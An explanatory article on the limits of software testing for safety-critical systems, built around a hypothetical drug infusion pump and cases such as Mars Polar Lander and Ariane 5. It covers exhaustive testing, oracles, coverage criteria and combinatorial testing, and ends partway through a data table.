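# Why testing cannot prove complex software safe, and how the remaining risk is argued instead

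## What it means for software to be correct, reliable or safe

Software testing means running a program on chosen cases and checking what it does. For a program whose mistakes do little harm, a good set of tests may be enough. A program that controls a drug pump or an aircraft must not hurt anyone in any situation it will meet, and nobody has tried most of those situations. Testing alone cannot establish that the program is safe, so engineers and regulators add other kinds of support, such as statistics, mathematical proof, independent safeguards and written safety arguments. The reasoning depends on a few terms that specialists do not always use in the same way.

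A hypothetical drug infusion pump stands by a hospital bed and pushes a drug into a patient's vein. Ten times a second its controller, a small computer, reads four values: the rate the nurse has set, the flow in the tube, the pressure in the tube and the volume left in the bag. Each value is a 16-bit number with 65,536 possibilities, and the four together have more combinations than anyone could try. The controller sets the motor's speed from these readings and from what it has stored since it started. The makers want fewer than one harmful overdose per 10 million hours of use. Reaching 10 million hours would take one pump about 1,140 years of continuous use, or a thousand pumps about 14 months.

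### The basic terms, and the parts of a test

A *specification* states what a program must do. The pump's specification might require the flow to stay within 5% of the rate the nurse has set. A *fault* is a defect in the program or its design, such as a calculation that gives the wrong result when the bag is almost empty. A *failure* occurs when the running program does something wrong, such as driving the motor at twice the proper speed. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault dormant until it produces an *error*, a wrong value or condition somewhere inside the system. Many errors never lead to a failure. For example, the pump's controller may overwrite a bad stored number before using it.

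A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For the pump, the hazard is an overdose, where more drug enters the vein than the patient should have. *Risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a pump that often runs slightly fast may carry less risk than one that very rarely empties the whole bag in a minute. How much risk people should tolerate is a separate question.

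A single test consists of an input, a starting state, a run and a judgement of the output. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treat a program's output as a function of both its inputs and its internal state. A design flaw may cause a wrong output at once, or it may corrupt the state and spoil a later output. The same four readings could therefore give the right motor speed in the pump's first minute and the wrong one in its ninth hour.

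The *oracle* is whatever is used to judge whether the output is right, such as an engineer with a measuring jug, a table of expected flows or a second program. Judging takes time, so a test often lasts much longer than the run itself, as Butler and Finelli note. An oracle can also be incomplete. If the table of expected flows has no upper limit for small children, the pump can pass every test and still be dangerous on a children's ward.

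### Correct but unsafe

Software is *correct* if it meets its specification, *reliable* if it seldom fails in use, and *safe* if it does not cause unacceptable harm. A program either meets its specification or does not, whereas reliability is measured by how often the program fails, which depends on how people use it. Safety also depends on the program's surroundings. Nancy Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that equating safety with reliability is one of the most pervasive assumptions in engineering, and argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

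Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999 during its descent. Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to signal contact with the ground, and on contact the software was to shut down the engines. As a precaution, the system requirements prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure the engineers later raised to 40. The software specification omitted this requirement. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes what probably followed.

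The legs unfolded about a minute before the lander came down to 40 metres. In ground tests, the jolt of unfolding usually made the sensors signal contact for 5 to 33 milliseconds. The program sampled each sensor every 10 milliseconds and took two contact readings in a row as a landing, so any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to count as a landing. The program stored that result. At 40 metres it checked the sensors, which by then no longer signalled contact, marked them as healthy and acted on the stored result. The engines would have stopped with the lander moving at about 13 metres per second, and it would have hit the ground at about 20. The code for the next lander, planned for 2001, had one extra line that reset the stored value.

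Testing did not catch the mistake, partly because the requirement was no longer in the software specification. Unit tests, which exercise one piece of a program at a time, check the requirements listed there. In June 1998 engineers did unfold the legs with the landing code running, and they saw no false landing. But the code also registered nothing when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a real one.

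The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could only say that this cause was likely. Two trials with the 2001 lander's legs, at temperatures like those on Mars, supported it. In both, at least one leg gave a false signal that would have stopped the engines too early.

Leveson considers the software correct because it did what its requirements laid down, but JPL writes of "software errors", and the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team named "inadequate software design and systems test" as the underlying cause. They disagree less than they seem to, because the program met the software specification but violated the system requirements from which engineers had derived it. Whether it was correct depends on which document it is judged against. Definitions of "failure" differ too. For Leveson, a component that satisfies its requirements has not failed, however bad the result.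 Avižienis and colleagues also count a failure where the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A textbook chapter, *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, reviews the definitions in international standards and finds no term for software that meets its specification but acts wrongly in a case the specification left out. The pump's target avoids the dispute because it counts harmful overdoses whether or not anyone wrote a requirement against them.

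A specification can also cover a situation and get it wrong. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in bad weather. Reverse thrust is catastrophic in the air, so the aircraft's systems kept the thrust reversers and the ground spoilers (wing panels that help slow the aircraft) locked until the landing gear's shock absorbers compressed. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*, the right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway and the left wheels nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers did not unlock until then. The aircraft overran the runway, struck an embankment and burned. Investigators concluded that the braking software had done what its specification required, according to the section *Reliability requirements* in Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*.

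The designers had used a signal from the landing gear to tell whether the aircraft was on the ground. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) gives a simplified account of the accident, in which the reversers wait for the wheels to turn, a condition that in fact governed the wheel brakes. Jackson draws the general rule that the critical property should be stated in terms of the world outside the computer. For a radiotherapy machine, that property is that the patient does not receive an excessive dose, and a correct beam setting in the code is only a means to that end.

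The infusion pump could go wrong in the same way if a nurse hangs a bag of the drug at double strength. None of the four readings shows the drug's strength, so the controller delivers the flow the nurse set. It meets every line of the specification, but the patient gets twice the intended dose.

Gaps of this sort have also occurred since the 1990s. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road away from any crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Fortune (2019), US accident investigators wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

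### Unreliable but safe

The first launch of the Space Shuttle is the opposite case. Four of the Shuttle's five onboard computers ran identical software. The fifth ran a backup program written by a different company, in case a single fault disabled all four at once. On Friday 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the scheduled launch, astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup but could not synchronise it with the others. Garman (1981) explains why in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*. The main computers were fetching some of their data one cycle early. The backup's designers had made it ignore any channel on which data arrived at an unexpected time, so that a failing main system could not corrupt it. As a result, it ignored two channels it needed. NASA called off the launch, cleared the problem by switching the computers off and on again, and flew on Sunday.

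The system had failed publicly at its job, but the failure put nobody in danger. Engineers call a design *fail-safe* if its failures leave it in a harmless state. The pump's makers could do something similar by having the controller stop the motor and sound an alarm whenever its readings disagree. A pump that stopped twice a day would be unreliable, but those stops would not overdose anyone.

Stopping a pump can also be a hazard, because some patients depend on a steady supply of a drug. Leveson describes a standing conflict in design between retreating to a safe state and continuing to operate at a greater risk of an accident. The target for the invented pump covers only overdoses, which a stopped pump cannot cause, so it treats stopping as safe.

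### Why a fixed defect produces failures that look random

A program does not wear out as a motor bearing does. Butler and Finelli point out that software faults are there from the start and stay there unless someone repairs them, so strictly speaking a program is either correct or incorrect, and its "reliability" has no meaning. Chance enters through the program's inputs, which arrive in an unpredictable order. Some of them trigger the fault, so failures are as irregular as the inputs.

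The Shuttle fault arose after programmers added a shared routine to the start-up sequence about two years before the flight and slightly lengthened a delay inside it about a year later. From then on, each time the first computer was switched on, there was a 1 in 67 chance that the timing would be off by one cycle. The code was the same at every start, so whether the fault appeared depended only on the moment of switching on. Garman adds that the problem had apparently turned up in a laboratory about four months before the flight. Testers who see such a fault once and cannot reproduce it are tempted to blame the laboratory equipment.

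Butler and Finelli put the idea into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a single input makes the program fail, and suppose *p* stays constant. The probability of at least one failure in *n* inputs is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *K* inputs arrive per hour for *t* hours, then *n* = *Kt*, and for small *p* the expression is very nearly 1 − e^(−*Ktp*). The same formula describes failures that occur at random at a constant average rate, here *Kp* per hour. Engineers can therefore give software a failure rate even though it never wears out.

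The pump's controller takes 36,000 sets of readings an hour. If every failure caused a harmful overdose, the target of one per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, would require *p* to be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹², or one failure in about 360 billion sets of readings. Butler and Finelli use the term "ultrareliability" only for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the pump's target is exactly at that threshold.

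The hourly rate of harmful overdoses is a more dependable measure than the failure figure per reading. The formula treats inputs as independent draws, but readings a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same, so real failures would tend to come in bunches. One wrong motor command lasting a tenth of a second would also hardly change the dose. The hourly rate still depends on how the pump is used as well as on the program. If the pump is moved from an adult ward to a children's ward, where nurses set much lower rates, the failure rate may change even though the code has not.

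### From one test to all future use

In 1969 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra told a NATO conference in Rome that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". *Verification and Validation (V&V)* explains that a tester will see a failure only by giving the program an input that triggers it. A program that passes its tests could therefore still fail on some other input.

Suppose the pump passes a test at 50 millilitres an hour, with a full bag and normal pressure, one minute after being switched on. The engineer has observed how it responds to one input from one starting state, and has checked the result against a table of expected flows. The claim that the pump is safe covers every set of readings it will ever take, after every possible history of use, in every ward that buys one. It also covers dangers that nobody thought to put in the table.

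## Why every case cannot be tried

One way to close that gap would be *exhaustive testing*, which means running a program on every possible input and state. This would prove the pump safe if the testers could run every case and knew the correct result for each, and if the test conditions matched those on the ward.

*Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) guidance for its reviewers, covers the danger that several copies of one program share a hidden fault and all fail at once. Reviewers may set that danger aside if tests cover every combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change of operating mode. The applicant must also check all outputs against results specified in advance, and the tested system must accurately represent the one installed in the plant. The NRC adds that digital systems, apart from a few with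 relatively simple designs, "cannot be fully tested".

### Counting the cases

Dijkstra based his doubts about testing on a calculation. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he described a computer at his university that multiplied numbers of 27 bits, or binary digits. Each of the two factors could take 2²⁷ values, so there were 2⁵⁴ (about 18 million billion) different multiplications to check. The machine could do 2¹⁴ (16,384) of them a second, so trying each one once would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, which Dijkstra rounded to 30,000 years.

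Modern computers could try every case in that example. At a billion multiplications a second, one processor would get through all 2⁵⁴ in about seven months, and a thousand processors could finish in five hours. But processors now commonly multiply 64-bit numbers, which form 2¹²⁸ pairs, and the same thousand processors would need about 10¹⁹ years to test those. Each extra bit of input doubles the number of cases, so a computer a thousand times faster can cover only about ten more bits of input in the same time.

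The pump's four readings total 64 bits, so a single step of its controller has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. Testing them all at a million a second would take about 585,000 years. A rich manufacturer might still manage it, because a thousand computers each running a billion tests a second would need only about seven months.

That is the work for one step from one starting state, but the controller also acts on stored data. Elks, Deloglos and colleagues (2018), in *Specification of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study*, give a formula: a program with *n* modes and *m* stored variables, each with *p* possible values, has *n* × *p*^*m* states. Suppose the pump's controller has two modes, running and stopped, and stores a single 16-bit number, such as the last flow reading. That gives it 131,072 states, and testers must try each one with all 2⁶⁴ sets of readings. At a million tests a second, this would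 take 77 billion years. Real controllers store much more than one number, and Elks and colleagues consider the state space of even a modest device with ordinary control software effectively infinite.

Testers who cannot set the stored values directly must reach them by feeding in one set of readings after another. One second of use contains ten sets of readings, and the number of possible one-second sequences has 193 digits. Timing adds further cases. The Shuttle's start-up fault, for instance, appeared only if someone switched on the first computer at the wrong moment.

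Many of these sequences describe impossible events, such as a bag refilling itself between two readings. Excluding them would greatly shorten the list, but someone has to decide which sequences are impossible, and a loose sensor can produce the same readings as a bag refilling itself.

Cases that will never arise in the pump's use also matter, because nobody knows in advance which ones those are. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered the same problem for the multiplier, which would perform only a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications in its working life. A programmer who writes "the product of *a* and *b*" does not know the values of *a* and *b* and does not want to know them, and can ignore them only if the machine multiplies every pair correctly. A nurse relies on the pump in the same way, without asking whether anyone has tried this rate with this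 much left in the bag. A well-chosen sample of far fewer cases can support the weaker claim that the pump seldom fails on the inputs it usually receives.

### Components small enough to test completely

Dijkstra presented the remark about the absence of bugs as a corollary of the multiplier argument, this time with the word "never", which is too strong if taken literally. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, and at a million tests a second a computer can try them all in 72 minutes. If the function keeps nothing in memory and every answer is right, the function is correct. A newsletter essay, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, makes this point about any function with a finite set of inputs. It adds that a tester can settle a limited claim about a function with infinitely many inputs, such as that a program handles every date within 10,000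 years of today (about 7 million dates).

Dijkstra's remark is more careful in context. In *Structured programming*, it directly follows a sentence about programs whose number of inputs is "so fantastically high" that sampling cannot demonstrate their correctness. The remark holds for such programs when they are treated as black boxes.

Few real components are small enough to test completely. Elks and colleagues consider a piece of control code whose decisions depend on 36 yes-or-no conditions, which they describe as not uncommon. Those conditions have 2³⁶ combinations, or about 69 billion. At the 1,000 tests a second they assume, testing every combination would take 2.2 years, and storing a ten-byte record of each result would take 687 gigabytes. A faster test bench could finish in a day, but engineers would have to repeat the tests for every such piece of code. Elks and colleagues judged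 that the NRC's standard of complete testing suits only extremely simple systems and had never proved practical for a typical control device.

Designers can, however, make a component simple on purpose. The pump's makers could add a separate cut-off that reads only the flow and stops the motor if the flow exceeds a fixed maximum. With one 16-bit reading and no memory, the cut-off has 65,536 cases. Even at the pump's pace of ten readings a second, testers could run them all on the finished device in under two hours. If nurses can adjust the maximum, there are two 16-bit values, and testing every combination would take nearly 14 years. If the cut-off waits for two high readings in a row, so that one stray signal does not stop the drug, it needs memory, which adds more cases.

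At a million tests a second, the examples compare as follows.

| What the testers try | Number of cases | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off with one 16-bit reading | 65,536 | less than a tenth of a second |
| Function of one 32-bit number | 2³² | 72 minutes |
| Code with 36 yes-or-no conditions | 2³⁶ | 19 hours |
| Dijkstra's multiplier | 2⁵⁴ | about 570 years |
| One step of the pump, fixed memory | 2⁶⁴ | about 585,000 years |
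| One step, two modes and one stored number | 2⁸¹ | 77 billion years |
| One second of readings | 2⁶⁴⁰ | about 10¹⁷⁹ years |

Testing a large program part by part gives only limited assurance that the whole program works. Dijkstra reckoned that if each of *N* parts has a probability *p* of being right, the probability that the whole program works is at most *p*^*N*. For a thousand parts, each 99.9% likely to be right, that limit is about 37%. The formula assumes that mistakes in different parts are independent, and it leaves out mistakes in how the parts fit together.

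### Why no general procedure can pick the right tests

If nobody can try every case, a procedure might still be able to select a few that are enough. Howden (1976) made this idea precise in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*. A set of tests is *reliable* for a program if, whenever the program is incorrect, at least one test in the set reveals it. A program that passes a reliable set is therefore correct.

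Every program has a small reliable test set. If the program fails on some input, a set containing just that input is reliable, and if the program is correct, any set is reliable. But it is hard to find such a set without already knowing where the program fails. Howden proved that no effective procedure can produce a reliable set for every program.

The reason goes back to Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For any program M, we can build a second program, P, that takes a whole number *n*, runs M for *n* steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. If the specification requires P always to output 0, then P is correct exactly when M never stops.

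Suppose some procedure could supply a finite, reliable set of tests for P. Every test would finish, because P always does. If any test gave 1, M would have stopped. If they all gave 0, P would be correct, so M would never stop. Running the tests would therefore show whether M stops, but Turing showed that no procedure can determine this for every M.

Henry Gordon Rice proved a broader result in a 1951 dissertation. If a property concerns what programs do, rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. One such property is "never commands more than the maximum motor speed". The result does not cover properties of the text, such as "contains fewer than 1,000 lines", which a computer can check easily.

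These theorems concern procedures that must work for all programs, so they don't rule out proving one particular program correct. The pump's controller may well be an easy case. A checking tool can also avoid the theorems' limits by sometimes giving no verdict, or by rejecting some safe programs out of caution. The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A real controller has finite memory and so a finite number of states, and a long enough search could in principle settle any question about it. For the pump, then, the obstacle to testing everything is the number of cases.

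Another approach is to restrict the kind of program being tested. In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow accepts that the general problem has no solution and offers a test method for control logic that fits a *finite-state machine*, a model with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. The pump's operating modes could fit one, with the states idle, running, paused and alarm. But testers need some assurance about how many states the real code has. If the code has a fifth state that it enters only after a thousand pauses, no test with fewer pauses will find it.

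### Knowing the right answer

A complete run of the multiplier would produce 18 million billion results, and the testers would have to check each one. No printed table is that long, so they would need a second multiplier for comparison, and they would have to establish that it was correct too.

Testers call this the *oracle problem*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes it as less well solved than the problem of generating test inputs. The survey compares real oracles with a hypothetical one that always gives the right answer, which is unattainable in all but the most trivial cases. An oracle is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong result and *complete* if it never rejects a right one, and in general it cannot be both. For the pump, soundness matters more, because an oracle that accepts an overdose can lead to a patient's death,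 while a false alarm takes up an afternoon of the testers' time.

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications by where the oracle comes from. In 317 it comes from a formal specification, and in 245 from another source, such as the documentation or an earlier version of the program. Another 76 use failures that are obvious in any program, such as a crash. In the remaining 56, a person must judge the results, and the aim is to reduce that person's work. Looking for crashes would do little to show that the pump is safe, because it can deliver an overdose without crashing.

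Recognising an overdose is easier than knowing the correct motor speed for every set of readings. If the flow reads low and the pressure high, engineers may disagree about whether the motor should slow down or stop, but they can agree that it must not empty the bag. An oracle that checks only for a dangerous dose would be enough for the pump's safety target, though it would still need a dose limit for every drug and every patient.

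In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker considered programs without a practical oracle. According to Howden, she suggested that the best course might be to write a second program for the same task, perhaps a simpler and slower one, and compare the two programs' results. For the multiplier, the second program could add the same number repeatedly. The comparison reveals a fault only where the results differ, so it will miss an error if both sets of programmers misread a requirement in the same way. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) likewise treats agreement among accepted programs as evidence about a particular benchmark, not proof that the programs conform to the specification, and adds a separate check by people.

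Testers can also compare related runs of the same program, a method known as *metamorphic testing*. They may not know the product of two long numbers, but swapping the numbers must not change it. If the two runs give different results, at least one is wrong. Matching results do not show that either is right, because a multiplier that always returned zero would pass every swap. Similarly, doubling the pump's set rate should double the flow, at least within its normal range, but a pump that always delivered twice the set rate would also pass. Barr and colleagues class such relations as partial oracles, which can be used to check the output for some inputs but not others.

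Language models now write many tests and can produce inputs and expected results in bulk. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, finds that the expected results often do not come from a specification. Expected results that rest only on the model's own knowledge can be wrong without any sign of it.

A language model writing a test often takes the expected result from the code under test. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured what happens when that code is faulty. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three open-source projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed but that some test could detect. A language model then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 2.4% to 4.8% of its tests revealed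 the fault, while 8% to 17% passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. A programmer who later repaired the fault would therefore see a test fail.

The procedure explains much of this. Like the tools it imitated, it had the model revise each test, up to six times, until the test passed on the code it was given. This suits *regression testing*, which checks that a later change has not altered what a program already did. But it assumes that the program was right to begin with, so it cannot check whether that is true. Even after several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code.

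### When the test does not match the world

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 30 seconds after lift-off, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the units that measured the rocket's attitude and movement. The rocket carried two of these units so that one could take over if the other broke down, and both had the same hardware and software.

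Each unit ran a routine that aligned its sensors before launch. The routine served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. The software came from Ariane 4, which had needed this so that a late hold in the countdown would not require 45 minutes or more of realignment. One of the routine's results depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The program converted this result from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number grew too large. The conversion failed and the unit shut down, about 0.05 seconds after its backup had done so for the same reason. The main computer treated the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

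The board concluded that one kind of ground test, with simulated signals for the planned flight, would have exposed this fault, so finding it did not require 2⁶⁴ tests. The supplier had rigorously tested the units against heat, vibration and other environmental stresses, beyond the levels expected on Ariane 5, but never with that rocket's countdown and trajectory. The project's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' specification.

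In simulations of the whole flight, software models stood in for the two units. The project had planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it considered them fully qualified and partly because the test signals could not match the precision of the sensors. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier tests, or use on Ariane 4, had validated the units for a new rocket. After the accident, engineers ran the real software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, describes the original tests as not "sufficiently representative".

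More tests against the same specification might not have helped. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any *exception*, an error condition such as the failed conversion. The designers had been thinking of random hardware breakdowns, where a backup can take over. If a tester had fed in a very large value, the unit would have stopped, as specified. An engineer watching might well have seen the danger, but an automatic check against that rule would have recorded a pass. The board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors". It also objected to the project's habit of considering software correct until shown to be at fault, and recommended the reverse.

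The invented pump has a similar weakness. Suppose an air bubble in the tube makes the flow sensor read low. The controller speeds up the motor to compensate, as its specification requires, and the patient receives too much of the drug. Testers who tried all 2⁶⁴ combinations would have included every reading the bubble can cause and marked them as passed. Their list covers every reading the sensors can report, but not the ways a reading can be false.

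### Looking inside

*Black-box testing* judges a program only by its inputs and outputs. Dijkstra used the counting argument against this practice and concluded that "our only hope lies in not regarding the mechanism as a black box". Someone who studies how a program works may be able to show that if it handles certain cases correctly, it must handle all the others correctly too.

The saving could be very large for the pump. Suppose an engineer reads the controller's code and finds that it uses the pressure and volume readings only to stop the motor, and otherwise calculates the speed from just the set rate and the measured flow, using no stored data. Stopping the motor cannot cause an overdose, so the engineer can leave the pressure and volume readings out of the search for excessive speeds. That leaves 2³² pairs of set rate and measured flow, which would take 72 minutes to test instead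 of 585,000 years, provided that the engineer has read the code correctly.

Reasoning through every case can also take more steps than a person can manage. Dijkstra considered a program with *N* successive either-or choices. There are 2^*N* routes through it, and following each route separately takes *N* × 2^*N* steps of reasoning. If the reader first works out the overall effect of each choice and then combines those effects, 3*N* steps are enough. For 36 choices, that is 108 steps instead of about 2.5 trillion. This method works only if the reader can state the effect of each choice briefly.

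Analysing a program's code also depends on true assumptions about the world. The Ariane engineers analysed every operation in their program that could raise an exception, found seven variables at risk and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to save processor time, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was wrong for the value that depended on horizontal speed, and the inquiry board found no evidence that anyone had checked that value against trajectory data.

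In *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra proposed that programmers write only "intellectually manageable programs", whose structure keeps the reasoning about their correctness short. He wanted programmers to stop looking for ways to establish the correctness of any given program, and hoped that reasoning about manageable ones might one day reduce the number of necessary tests to zero. This restriction also avoids the obstacle that Howden and Rice identified, because programmers no longer need a method that works for every program.

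## What a chosen set of tests can stand for

Testers who cannot run every case run some and conclude that the rest would work too. They need a reason to think that the untested cases behave like the tested ones.

The stress in a bridge's beams rises smoothly with the load, so a bridge that easily carries a 40-tonne lorry will also carry a 30-tonne lorry in the same place. One test with a very heavy load can therefore usually stand for tests with all the lighter ones. Software seldom has a heaviest case like this. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that the outputs of digital systems do not vary continuously with their inputs. Failures come from "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than from too much of some stress. In Ariane 5's software, for instance, the fatal conversion would have worked for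 32,767 and failed for 32,768.

Jackson concludes that a successful test for one input gives no information about a different but similar input. That is right if the tester knows nothing else about the program. But testers usually do know something else, and each way of choosing tests depends on a different assumption about how programs go wrong.

### Classes of input and their edges

Testers often divide the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, and test one or two values from each. This assumes that if the program handles one value in a class correctly, it handles the others correctly too. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) find this assumption reasonable in many cases, provided the testers have chosen suitable classes. For the pump, five tests could stand for all 65,536 values of the set rate if testers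 divided them into zero, low rates for children, ordinary rates, high rates and rates above the permitted maximum.

Testers usually take the classes from the specification, but the program may divide the inputs differently. Suppose the pump's code converts the set rate to hundredths of a millilitre and stores it as an integer that cannot exceed 32,767. Any rate above 327.67 millilitres an hour then cannot be stored correctly. That limit is not in the specification, so testers who treat rates from 100 to 500 as one class and try only 200 will miss the fault.

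A single value can also need a class of its own. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo cite the USS Yorktown, an American warship on which a zero in one database field made a program divide by zero. The error crashed the local network and disabled the ship. A tester who had grouped zero with other small numbers could easily have missed the error.

*Boundary-value testing* adds cases at the edge of each class and just either side of it, because programmers often make mistakes there. If the pump must slow down when the bag holds 5 millilitres or less, and the code says "less than 5", only a test at exactly 5 will show the difference. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database library, test it at its limits, such as the maximum number of columns in a table, and then beyond them to check that it reports an error. They also mark boundaries in the code so that a tool can confirm that the tests reached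 both sides. A tester who works only from the specification would not know about the pump's boundary at 327.67.

### Covering the code

Testers who can see the code can also measure what share of it their tests run. This share is called the tests' *coverage*, and it is worth measuring because a test cannot reveal a fault in code that it never runs.

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) defines several measures of test coverage for aviation software. Full *statement coverage* means that the tests run every statement at least once. Full *decision coverage*, which is close to what programmers call *branch coverage*, means that every decision, such as an "if", comes out both true and false. A decision may combine several conditions, and *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each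 condition can change the outcome independently of the others.

The DO-178B guidance sorted aircraft software into levels according to a safety assessment. It required full statement coverage for levels A, B and C, full decision coverage for levels A and B, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) only for level A, the most critical.

Suppose the pump's motor may run only if the flow is below its maximum (A) and either the pressure is normal (B) or the pump started within the last minute (C), when high pressure is harmless. The rule is "A and (B or C)". The three conditions have eight combinations. One test in which the motor runs might be enough for statement coverage, and decision coverage takes two. MC/DC generally takes at least one more test than there are conditions, or four here.

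| Test | A: flow below maximum | B: pressure normal | C: just started | May the motor run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A has an effect of its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Tests 1 and 2 alone would give full decision coverage, but they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten the pressure and written only "A".

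The saving is much greater for long decisions. Hayhurst and colleagues report on 20,256 logical expressions in five units of level A software from two aircraft models. About 81% had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. For a decision with 36 conditions, MC/DC can take as few as 37 tests instead of 69 billion.

The four tests for the pump leave four combinations untried, so they can miss a fault. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes "(A and B) or C". All four tests still give the right answer, and they satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code as well. But for the first minute after every start, the motor will run however high the flow is. The testers would have caught this if they had made B false and C true in test 2. The changed set would also satisfy MC/DC for the intended rule, so finding the fault depends on which set they happen to choose.

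### Faults that full coverage misses

Even a very short program can have a serious fault despite full test coverage. This one sets the pump's motor speed in turns per minute. It allows two turns for each millilitre an hour, and corrects the result if the measured flow differs from the set rate.

```
if pressure > limit:
    speed = 0
else:
    speed = 2 * rate * (rate / flow)
```

In one test the pressure is too high, and the motor stops. In another the pressure is normal, the rate is 50 and the flow is 40, and the program correctly gives a speed of 125. These two tests run every statement and take both branches. They also achieve MC/DC, because the decision has only one condition. But they miss a fault in one of those statements because they don't run it with a flow of zero. If the flow reads zero, as it might before the drug starts to move, the program divides by zero.

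The program also has no line that enforces a maximum speed, even if the specification sets one. When an air bubble makes the flow read 1 instead of 50, the program commands 5,000 turns a minute. A coverage tool lists only code that exists, so it cannot show that the speed check is missing.

For this reason, DO-178B called for tests based on the requirements and used coverage to measure how thorough those tests were. According to Hayhurst and colleagues, tests written from the code cannot find a requirement that the programmers left out, and testers who write them are tempted to accept whatever the code produces as the expected result. The language models described earlier accepted the code's output in the same way.

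### Testing a few factors at a time

Some failures occur only when several settings or inputs take particular values together. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives an example from US Food and Drug Administration recall records. A medical device failed when its altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and its total flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Testing each setting separately could have missed the failure.

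*Combination testing* covers every combination of values for any two settings, or for any three or more, without testing every possible set-up. Suppose the pump is used on an adult or children's ward, runs on mains or battery power, and has a standard or narrow tube. There are eight possible set-ups, but four tests can cover every pair of values.

| Test | Ward | Power | Tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adult | mains | standard |
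| 2 | adult | battery | narrow |
| 3 | children's | mains | narrow |
| 4 | children's | battery | standard |

Any two columns contain all four possible combinations. The tests would therefore expose a failure that always occurs with battery power and a narrow tube, but would miss one that occurs only when those two are combined with a children's ward.

The method saves more tests as the number of settings grows, because each test covers many combinations at once. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 set-ups. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, and each trio has eight combinations of values, which makes 960 combinations to cover. A single test covers 120 of them. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows a set of 13 tests that covers all 960. With 34 settings there are 17 billion set-ups,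 but 33 tests can cover every trio. For *n* settings with *v* values each, the number of tests needed to cover every group of *t* settings grows in proportion to *v*^*t* log *n*. Adding settings therefore requires few extra tests, but the number rises quickly as the groups get larger.

The required group size depends on how many factors it takes to trigger a failure. NIST began studying this in 1999, and the 2010 guide brings together six sets of data. The table gives the percentage of failures triggered by the stated number of factors or fewer.

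| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
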